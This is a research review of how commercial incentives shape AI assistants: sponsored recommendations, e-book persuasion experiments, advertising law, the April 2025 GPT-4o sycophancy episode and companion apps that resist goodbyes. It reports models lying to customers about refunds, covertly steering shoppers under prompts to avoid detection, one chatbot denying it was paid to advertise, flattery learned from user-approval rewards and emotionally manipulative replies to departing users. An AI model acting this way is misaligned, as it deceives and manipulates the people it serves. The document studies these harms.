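The models received the same prompts, so the gap between Claude's 1% and the other models' 60% or more on payday loans must come from how their developers built them. A developer can therefore build a model that declines to promote a harmful product even when its operator has named the sponsor. More capable models do not always treat customers better. In the flight test, larger Claude and Gemini models treated customers much better than smaller ones did, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models treated them worse.

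A model's resistance to sponsors also varies with the product. GPT-5.1 never advertised study tools but readily promoted payday loans, and Claude did the reverse. Claude may have learned to recognise predatory lending as harmful without learning to avoid unnecessary ads.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found a similar spread among 18 mostly newer models in customer service. Each model first had to show, in a neutral test, that it knew a customer was owed something, such as a refund to their card. It then dealt with a simulated customer under a prompt that gave it a business reason to refuse. GPT-5.5 never lied about what the customer was owed. Claude Opus 4.8 lied in at most 1.6% of cases, Grok 4.3 in 22% to 26%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 36% to 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52% to 54%.

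When the prompt directly ordered the model to lie, GPT-5.5 still never did, while Gemini 3.5 Flash lied in more than 84% of cases. In the same study, further training on honest replies significantly reduced lying under the business incentive, though the researchers tried this on only a few open models. Refusing a refund is a different task from recommending a flight, so GPT-5.5's results do not establish that it would resist pressure to favour a sponsor.

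A developer's restraint also protects only the people who use its models. If one model refuses to push payday loans, a lender's website can use another that will.

### Favouring a sponsor through questions

No one appears to have repeated the Mumbai test on models released since summer 2026. The closest work is a small simulation in Li (2026), *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol questioned a shopper before a purchase. A separate recommender, with no information about any sponsor, then chose between two products based on the shopper's answer.

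In one of Li's examples, a shopper cares most about a particular feature of headphones, less about comfort and least about battery life. The first pair scores 9 out of 10 on that feature and 4 on comfort. The second scores 4 and 10, and the batteries are equally good. If the assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, the shopper truthfully answers "comfort", and the recommender picks the second pair, even though the first would have suited the shopper much better.

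In some trials, Li told GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from the sale of one product but that the model should remain helpful. The recommender chose the sponsor's product in 16 of 40 cases (40%), the same share as with neutral questions. When Li told the model to ask about the strength of the sponsor's product and leave out that of its rival, the share rose to 70%. Twelve of the 40 simulated shoppers ended up with a worse product and none with a better one.

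The mild version was weaker than the flight test's prompts, which instructed the model to favour the sponsors, so it does not show that GPT-6 Sol would pass that test. The stronger version shows that the model would carry out a one-sided scheme if told to, and such a scheme could be hard to spot from the recommendation alone. An AI judge checked 20 of these conversations and found every final recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. The judge found the problem only when it assessed whether the question had covered the important differences between the products.

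## Experiments on people shopping with a sponsored assistant

Shoppers can ignore a model that favours a sponsor. To find out how many do, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran the two experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 people in the United States in early 2026. They preregistered both experiments by filing their predictions and planned analysis in advance.

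### Choosing an e-book

The participants all read e-books regularly. They browsed a catalogue of 5,495 well-rated Kindle titles, priced between $2.99 and $10, and picked one to receive afterwards. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid people the price instead, but nobody knew this during the study.) Software marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. It chose them at random, so they were on average no better or worse than the others. Each participant shopped in one of five ways:

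- Search: a results page showed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top.
- Chat with placement: an AI assistant showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- Chat with persuasion: the model wrote the descriptions, under a system prompt that told it to "strongly nudge" people towards the sponsored book and never mention the sponsorship.
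- Persuasion with a label: the model had the same aim, but participants received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- Concealed persuasion: the prompt also told the model to be subtle, avoid detection and keep its descriptions similar in length.

Each person in a chat condition got one of five models at random: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

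| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Change after learning the truth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
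| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Books were marked as sponsored at random, so about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book without any promotion. Subtracting this baseline, Qiu and Mei estimate that open persuasion raised the share by about 41 percentage points and concealed persuasion by about 21.

### Placement and persuasion

Moving the sponsored books from a search page into a chat raised the share of people who chose them by 4.4 points, which could be due to chance. Telling the model to persuade people raised the share by another 34.4 points.

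The two chat conditions also differed in their book descriptions. People in the placement condition read catalogue text, while those in the persuasion condition read text that the model had written for them. Fluent, personal descriptions might increase sales of all books, sponsored or not. But the software picked the sponsored books at random, so nothing would have led a model without a sales instruction to describe them more warmly than the rest. The instruction is still by far the most likely cause of the gap.

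The models followed it by treating the books unequally. A sponsored thriller might get a paragraph about why it suited this particular reader, while a rival might get only one flat sentence, or praise followed by a warning about its slow pace. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Provably false praise was rare, but it appeared about 3 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others.

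People were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the model attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. Praise tailored to the reader was also associated with more sponsored choices, but less strongly. Salvi and colleagues did not assign these techniques at random, so the techniques may not have caused the choices. Still, the pattern suggests that a model can sell one product largely by presenting the alternatives less favorably.

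Under the concealment instruction, the models tailored less of their praise and described the other books more fully. Sponsored choices fell by a third, but only 14.6% of people noticed any bias, not much more than in the conditions without persuasion. A company that feared discovery could accept fewer sponsored choices to make the bias harder to notice.

### What the label changed

With both the label and the warning, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%. The margin of error runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the label may have had an effect that the study was too small to establish. The comparison is also slightly less reliable than the others, because the labelled group took part about three weeks after the unlabelled one. Even a fall of 15.2 points would leave 46% choosing a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when the model was not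 persuading.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't use it to judge the chatbot's arguments. The models wrote much as before, but occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The survey behind the 35.1% detection score asked about bias, not about advertising. Someone who saw that a book was sponsored but thought the recommendation was fair would have answered "no" and scored zero, so the score does not show that two thirds of people missed the label.

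### The book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. About a third kept it in every condition, with no statistically significant differences. The researchers take this as evidence of "genuine conviction", since people who had given in to pressure should have been more likely to take the money.

The test is weak evidence for that conclusion. About two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most of them had little at stake in the choice. When the researchers offered $2 in a pilot, almost everyone took the cash. People may resist much harder when they are spending their own money on a holiday or taking out a loan.

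The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. In the persuasion condition, about 17% of those who had kept their book gave it up (26 of roughly 152), compared with about 8% after search. A few people in each group switched the other way. The fall was almost the same in the labelled condition, where people had known about the sponsorship all along. Being told that the study was about manipulation evidently affected them more than the label had.

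Participants in the persuasion condition were about as confident that their book was a good fit as those who had used search (3.79 and 3.85 out of 5), although following a random recommendation could have made them miss the book that suited them best. The sponsored books were no worse than the others, so the experiment could not measure the most serious harm, which is steering people to inferior or overpriced products, as a real sponsor might. A real sponsor might also match its product to the customer, which could make persuasion more effective than it was in the experiment.

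The prompt was much blunter than any instruction a company is known to have given its assistant. It made persuasion the model's main objective and, in the two conditions that hid the sponsorship, said that participants had consented to deception. All five models complied, so the 61.2% figure estimates what a determined company could achieve in one shopping session. Rates in the persuasion condition ranged from 48% for GPT-5.2 to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5, but with only about 80 people per model, these differences could be due to chance. Like the flight tests, the experiments involved no training, so they give little evidence about unintended goals.

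### Ads woven into everyday tasks

In an earlier study, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked brand names into its answers. The participants had not come to shop. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Ads That Talk Back*.

Their software sorted each request into one of 576 topics, picked a relevant product at random from a list of ten, and told the model to mention it subtly. It also used the chat to build a profile of the user's likely age, job, interests and personality. The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. The instructions allowed about 11 minutes for using it on tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. Some participants got no ads, some got unlabelled ads, and some got ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. Half of each group used GPT-3.5 and half used the stronger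 GPT-4o.

Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups shown ads noticed brands or products, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for sources. People who saw GPT-4o's unlabelled ads rated it more credible and helpful than people who saw no ads did. Each group had only about 30 people, so this difference is uncertain, but it casts doubt on user ratings as a way to find hidden ads.

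About half of the people with labelled ads noticed the link, and between two and four clicked on it, depending on which of the team's counts is right. Roughly 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising, and many told it to stop. When one person asked whether it was being paid to advertise, it said no. Another found that it had put an ad for Canva, a design tool, in the cover letter it was writing, so an employer could have read the ad.

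People rated GPT-4o's labelled ads lower than its unlabelled ones, and those who saw the label trusted the chatbot less. This is compatible with the e-book result, because Tang and colleagues mostly measured opinions, while Salvi and colleagues measured choices. A label can make people like an assistant less without making them much less likely to follow its advice.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

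No published experiment appears to have followed shoppers for weeks while their assistant favoured sponsors. Two studies from late 2026 cover parts of the question.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group kept an ordinary chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

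The quiet version had few opportunities to bring up basic income. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third had seen the chatbot mention it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% never saw a mention. Timing may explain some of the remaining gap between the quiet version and the open conversation, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the quiet arguments were weeks old. In a side test about social media, an initial effect had shrunk by 40% after three weeks.

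This suggests that an assistant would struggle to sell mattresses to someone asking about algebra. But people who ask for a product, as everyone in the e-book study did, give the assistant an opening to recommend one. They also often buy at once, so the persuasion does not need to last. The 61.2% figure therefore applies only to conversations in which someone is already choosing what to buy.

The other study, Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026), measured actual spending. Across 100 shopping, travel and service websites, it randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no assistant, a sales agent called Javo, or an agent running on a general-purpose model. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, with a margin of error from 5.1% to 14.9%. Returns and complaints stayed within limits set in advance, so there was no sign of widespread regret.

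Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo, which is a reason for caution. Javo also introduced itself as a shopping assistant on the seller's own site, where people expect a sales pitch. The trial does show that an assistant can change what people buy with their own money, but it did not test whether Javo could steer them towards a sponsor. The 10% cannot be compared directly with the e-book figures, because it includes visitors who never opened the chat and measures total revenue, not which product people chose. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) notes that techniques for steering people's choices often work less well at scale than in academic studies and can weaken with repetition, which is a more general reason to expect smaller effects in practice.

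Disclosure can sometimes have a large effect, though. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment in which chatbots offering loan renewals sold as well as proficient human staff, but telling customers at the start that they were dealing with a machine cut purchases by more than 79.7%. That disclosure concerned who was selling, not who was paying for advice, and people have since become far more used to chatbots. Results for one disclosure may therefore not carry over to another.

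### What US law requires

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices in the United States. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained how it applies the ban to ads that look like something else. Its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* covers promotional messages "integrated into and presented as non-commercial content". The statement predates ChatGPT by years, but that phrase describes a sponsored recommendation inside an answer well.

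An ad is deceptive under this policy if it misleads reasonable consumers about its true nature or source, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2015). Another firm, Revision Legal, adds that this applies even if every claim in the ad is true. The FTC considers the whole ad, including how closely it resembles the surrounding material and how easily people can tell the two apart. A company that ran the unlabelled or concealed versions of the e-book assistant on real customers would very probably break this rule.

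The labelled version has a much better chance of complying, because participants received a warning in advance and saw a label on each sponsored book. The policy concerns whether people can recognise an ad, and a company does not have to show that recognising it makes them less likely to buy. If the warning and labels were clear enough for ordinary shoppers, the assistant could comply even though more than half of participants still chose a sponsored book.

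One can reasonably argue that it would still be deceptive. The label applied to one book in five, but the instruction to sell affected all five descriptions. Someone who read that a rival novel was slow would have seen no label beside that remark, and shoppers had been warned only that the chatbot would promote some books, not that it would play down the others. They could therefore recognise the ad and still mistake the rest of the comparison for impartial advice. The slanted questions in Li's simulation raise the same problem, since a shopper who saw a label on the recommended headphones would still not know why the assistant had asked about comfort.

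The label result could also help a company that left labels off. A misleading omission generally has to be material, meaning likely to affect what people do. The FTC (2015) justified its policy by saying that knowing something is an ad "likely will affect the weight or credibility consumers give" it. A company could cite the e-book study to argue that the label made no significant difference to people's choices. The argument is weak, because the study did not rule out a fall of 15 points, and some people gave up their books once they learned the full story. The FTC also considers effects on whether people read an ad at all, which the study did not test.

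Section 5 separately bans unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The ban could cover harmful persuasion even when the sponsorship is labeled. Buying an e-book that is no worse than its rivals would hardly qualify as a substantial injury, but taking out an expensive loan might.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding commercial intent as a misleading omission if doing so is likely to change an average consumer's decision. It also bans giving consumers search results without clearly disclosing ads or payments for a higher ranking. That ban applies without proof that anyone changed their mind, so the company's argument about materiality would fail. It plausibly covers an assistant that answers a request for products with a ranked list, though the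 directive refers to search queries, not conversations.

A label is not a complete defence under the directive, which also prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and appreciably impair a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. A regulator could cite the e-book study as evidence that a model's selective warnings can steer people who have seen a label. The regulator would still have to show that the steering goes beyond the ordinary salesmanship the law allows.

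The Digital Services Act sets more detailed rules for online platforms, which must identify each ad as it appears, name the advertiser and whoever paid if that is someone else, and let users easily find the main reasons they are seeing it. The label in the e-book experiment, which said only "Sponsored", would not have been enough. Tang and colleagues' pop-up came closer because it listed the advertised products and explained the targeting, but hardly anyone opened it. The Act also bans manipulative interface designs, except where the consumer directive or data protection law already covers the practice.

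These platform rules might not apply to every assistant. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public, so it covers a marketplace that adds a shopping assistant more clearly than a standalone chatbot, whose conversations are private. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques on any service, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it would not ban steering someone to a different e-book.

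### Alternatives to relying on labels

Salvi and colleagues call labels necessary but insufficient. They suggest that regulators could require companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims, open system prompts to independent audits, or limit the persuasive techniques shopping assistants may use. Their results best support separation, since people chose sponsored products at a rate close to chance when the model had no instruction to sell. ChatGPT's labelled ads, which a separate system chooses, are closer to that condition than to the persuasion conditions.

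Limits on persuasion techniques would be harder to write. A ban on false statements would have removed very little of the persuasion in the e-book study. A ban on warnings about rival products would also stop an assistant from giving honest criticism. Tang and colleagues propose stricter rules for ads in high-stakes areas such as health, and ad controls that work inside the conversation. These controls would suit the many participants who told the chatbot to drop the ads and never clicked the link.

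## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

The models in the flight and e-book experiments had instructions to promote sponsors. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had learned in training to flatter users, without any instruction to do so. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged flattery. ChatGPT had no ads at the time and about 500 million weekly users.

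The version was an update to GPT-4o, the model most people got by default. OpenAI published a brief explanation of what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, three days later.

### Thumbs-up clicks in the reward signal

OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals. Some score whether an answer is correct or safe, others score whether users like it, and the company decides how much each one counts. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

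As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a user asks about opening a café that serves soggy cereal. The primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. Which answer gets the higher total score then depends on how much the thumbs signal counts.

| Weight of the thumbs signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
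|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Above a weight of one third, training favours the flattering answer. The developers would have chosen only the weight.

OpenAI has not said what weight it used or how it turned clicks into scores. Developers commonly train a second model to predict people's ratings, because users cannot rate every answer a model writes in training. The clicks are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people click soon after reading, and the café's owner may give a thumbs-up long before the café fails. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback".

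Besides the buttons, OpenAI collected ratings by showing ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times a day and asking which they preferred, according to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices, a method staff called "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare models. Some employees warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them for later updates.

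### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, as well as safety tests. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Experienced staff also talked to the model to judge how it behaved. The April update generally did well on the automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the experienced staff said it "felt" slightly off.

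None of the tests that could have stopped the release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made their work part of the release process. It therefore had to weigh favourable test results against a few people's impressions. It trusted the test results and released the update, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

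The New York Times published a fuller account in November 2025, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested several candidate versions on users. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and four employees said users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

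The same article reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, called Model Behavior, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had written in May that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the discussion stayed informal or started after the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the channel before the decision to approve HH, but they don't say when it was set up. The date would help establish whether the people who approved HH knew what was wrong with it.

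### What users saw

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential.

Other replies were more worrying. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The Verge described a screenshot in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. A Verge editor who entered the same text got a more measured reply. A model's replies are partly random and can also depend on earlier messages or saved memories, so these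 examples show that ChatGPT could give such replies but not how often it did.

OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, which it says reduced much of the harm but could not undo the training. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, an update from late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

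HH alone therefore cannot explain many of the worst reported cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH existed for most users, and took his own life in April. His parents sued OpenAI. It is difficult to tell from such cases how much the chatbot contributed, because people who are already unwell may use it more. OpenAI says this remains an open question.

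### Return visits and a goal for daily users

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. Some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. The Journal reported that internal dashboards showed how much GPT-4o added to the number of daily users, and that OpenAI promoted the figures at staff meetings. Someone who worked on the model said that training on user signals had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily use.

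OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". They often do, and a fall in return visits is a good sign that its answers are getting worse. But with HH, return visits rose along with the flattery.

Some users disliked GPT-5 because it flattered them less, calling it cold and saying they had lost a friend. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", an internal alert, telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to four employees.

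OpenAI also wanted a billion weekly users by then but missed the target, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In his December "code red" memo, which paused work on advertising, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances such feedback with expert review and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

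### What the states allege

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a "design feature" and accuses the company of exploiting users to raise its market value. It also alleges that Altman personally chose which features to release. According to Quartz (2026), Florida argues that constant affirmation makes people emotionally dependent and pushes them towards paid plans.

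Eleven days later, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covers advertising, user retention and sycophancy, Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

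In October eight more states sued OpenAI, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. They argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has protections for young people that many competing products lack, including parental controls and break reminders.

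The states have yet to prove these claims. Florida's phrase "design feature" also suggests that OpenAI intended the flattery. OpenAI designed a product that learned from approval, but the public evidence does not show that it meant the product to flatter. The subpoena could change this if it turns up messages in which managers discuss flattery as a way to bring people back.

### What OpenAI knew

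Two of the three tests for firm-designed exploitation are fairly easy to apply. OpenAI chose to reward thumbs-up clicks and to release HH. It could have done otherwise in both cases, since it had other candidate versions and the old model still worked. OpenAI did not intend the flattery itself, because its written rules discouraged it.

Before the release, OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk and that some testers were uneasy. Altman and other leaders had also been receiving strange emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. This was enough reason to test for sycophancy before the release, but it does not establish that the people in charge knew HH was harmful. The public evidence fits carelessness better than deliberate exploitation.

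The case against OpenAI is stronger for the period after the release. On 2 May it wrote that sycophantic behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance. At the time it was running GG, which Altman had in effect already called too sycophantic. OpenAI therefore knew about the trait and the kind of harm it could do, and it could have gone back to an older model. It may not have known how much harm GG was doing, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. OpenAI reportedly kept GG for its ability in maths, science and coding, which is a better reason than keeping people hooked, but the risk to a vulnerable user was the same.

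OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August comes closer to keeping a version because people return to it. By then the company could have had little doubt about the model's faults, and it restored the model only for paying customers. But those customers had openly asked for it, and OpenAI says it moved some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests from users attached to it. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it each day, about 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate, so retiring it no longer risked losing much usage.

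A company that chooses a version because users return to it more often would be exploiting them if it learned that something harmful was bringing them back and kept the version for that reason. OpenAI's usage data showed that people came back more with HH, and its tone team separately thought the model was too eager to please. Nobody has published evidence that a manager connected the two and approved HH because flattery was good for business.

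### An honest mistake under commercial pressure

Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, compared OpenAI's longer account to a good postmortem, the kind of report engineers write after a service breaks down. A lot supports this view. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, named the reward signal it had added, and admitted that it had overruled its testers. The flattery also embarrassed the company, which would have had no reason to knowingly release it in such an obvious form.

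Others think the mistake was predictable. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had seen as early as 2020 that emotionally vulnerable people were coming to rely on chatbots built with its technology. She told the Times that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Seven lawsuits reported by the Associated Press in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o itself too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

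Both views can be right. OpenAI's release process was good at catching faults that users dislike. If the April update had made ChatGPT rude, people would have clicked thumbs-down and come back less, and OpenAI would have seen this in the A/B test and stopped the update. Flattery improved the same measures. A company that repeatedly picks the version with the best ratings and the most return visits will therefore tend to let through faults that people enjoy, even if all its staff act in good faith. Competition makes this worse by giving managers a reason to trust the numbers and release quickly.

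### Tests for sycophancy since then

The obvious remedy is a measure that gets worse when the model flatters people. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned an early trial in which volunteers could comment on new versions.

OpenAI went further with GPT-5 and trained the model to be less sycophantic. According to the system card, the technical report that accompanied the model, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On OpenAI's test, where lower is better, the score fell 64%, from 14.5 for GPT-4o to 5.2 for GPT-5's main model, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*. In early trials on live users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying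 users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*.

These are OpenAI's own measurements, and a model trained on a sycophancy score may partly learn to flatter in ways the scorer doesn't detect. But the child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems. That month, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI also introduced a test for emotional reliance, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

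The Stanford team still found that GPT-5 could miss harmful patterns that developed over many messages. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. A test that scores one answer at a time could easily miss such patterns, because each reply can seem reasonably supportive while the whole conversation draws someone further into a delusion.

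## Companion chatbots that discourage users from leaving

Some people had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested when OpenAI retired it. ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool, whereas companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz sell relationships with artificial friends, partners and fictional characters that express feelings about the user. Julian De Freitas, who studies these apps at Harvard Business School, found in earlier research that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

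### How the apps earn money

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Their accounts are usually private, but Character.AI had to disclose some of its finances when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the court that the app had about 12 million monthly users and that active users spent an average of about two hours a day on it, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. In August the company took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads, or 44 cents per monthly user. It had introduced ads only in mid-2025, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

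Computing made up 45% of the company's costs. If that share held in August, computing cost about $6 million, more than twice what the ads brought in. Subscribers paid a flat fee, so an extra hour of chat probably lost the company money on average. Keeping someone in a conversation could benefit the company only if it made them more likely to subscribe, renew or come back, or if high usage impressed investors.

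Several design choices encourage long use. PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million characters, so a user who tires of one can start on another. The characters also talk as if they had needs. In the 1990s the sociologist Sherry Turkle argued that machines that seem to need care press people's "Darwinian buttons", even when people know the machines understand nothing. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) gives the example of the Tamagotchi, a toy pet from 1996 that died if its owner neglected it.

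Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, have catalogued "dark patterns" in chatbots, meaning designs that push users to act in the company's interest. They describe how chatbots exploit people's desire for connection to keep them paying, chatting and giving up their data, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*.

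### Twelve hundred goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the best evidence on one of these patterns. It first examines whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, people did so between 11.5% and 23.2% of the time, and more than half the time in some of the longest chats. An app can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave.

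The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and then send a goodbye like "I think I'll log off now." They repeated this 200 times on each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Showed ads at the time | Sold paid extras | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
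| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the top five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app, lowers it to 31%. The two apps with the highest rates both showed ads, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five. Six apps are too few to show that any business model causes the behaviour.

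The term "manipulative" also covers a wide range of replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a human friend might say without bad intent. But about one in eight manipulative replies described physically holding the user back or otherwise implied that the user could not leave without permission. These replies came after only four exchanges, so the behavior did not depend on a long relationship with the user.

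### What the replies did to people

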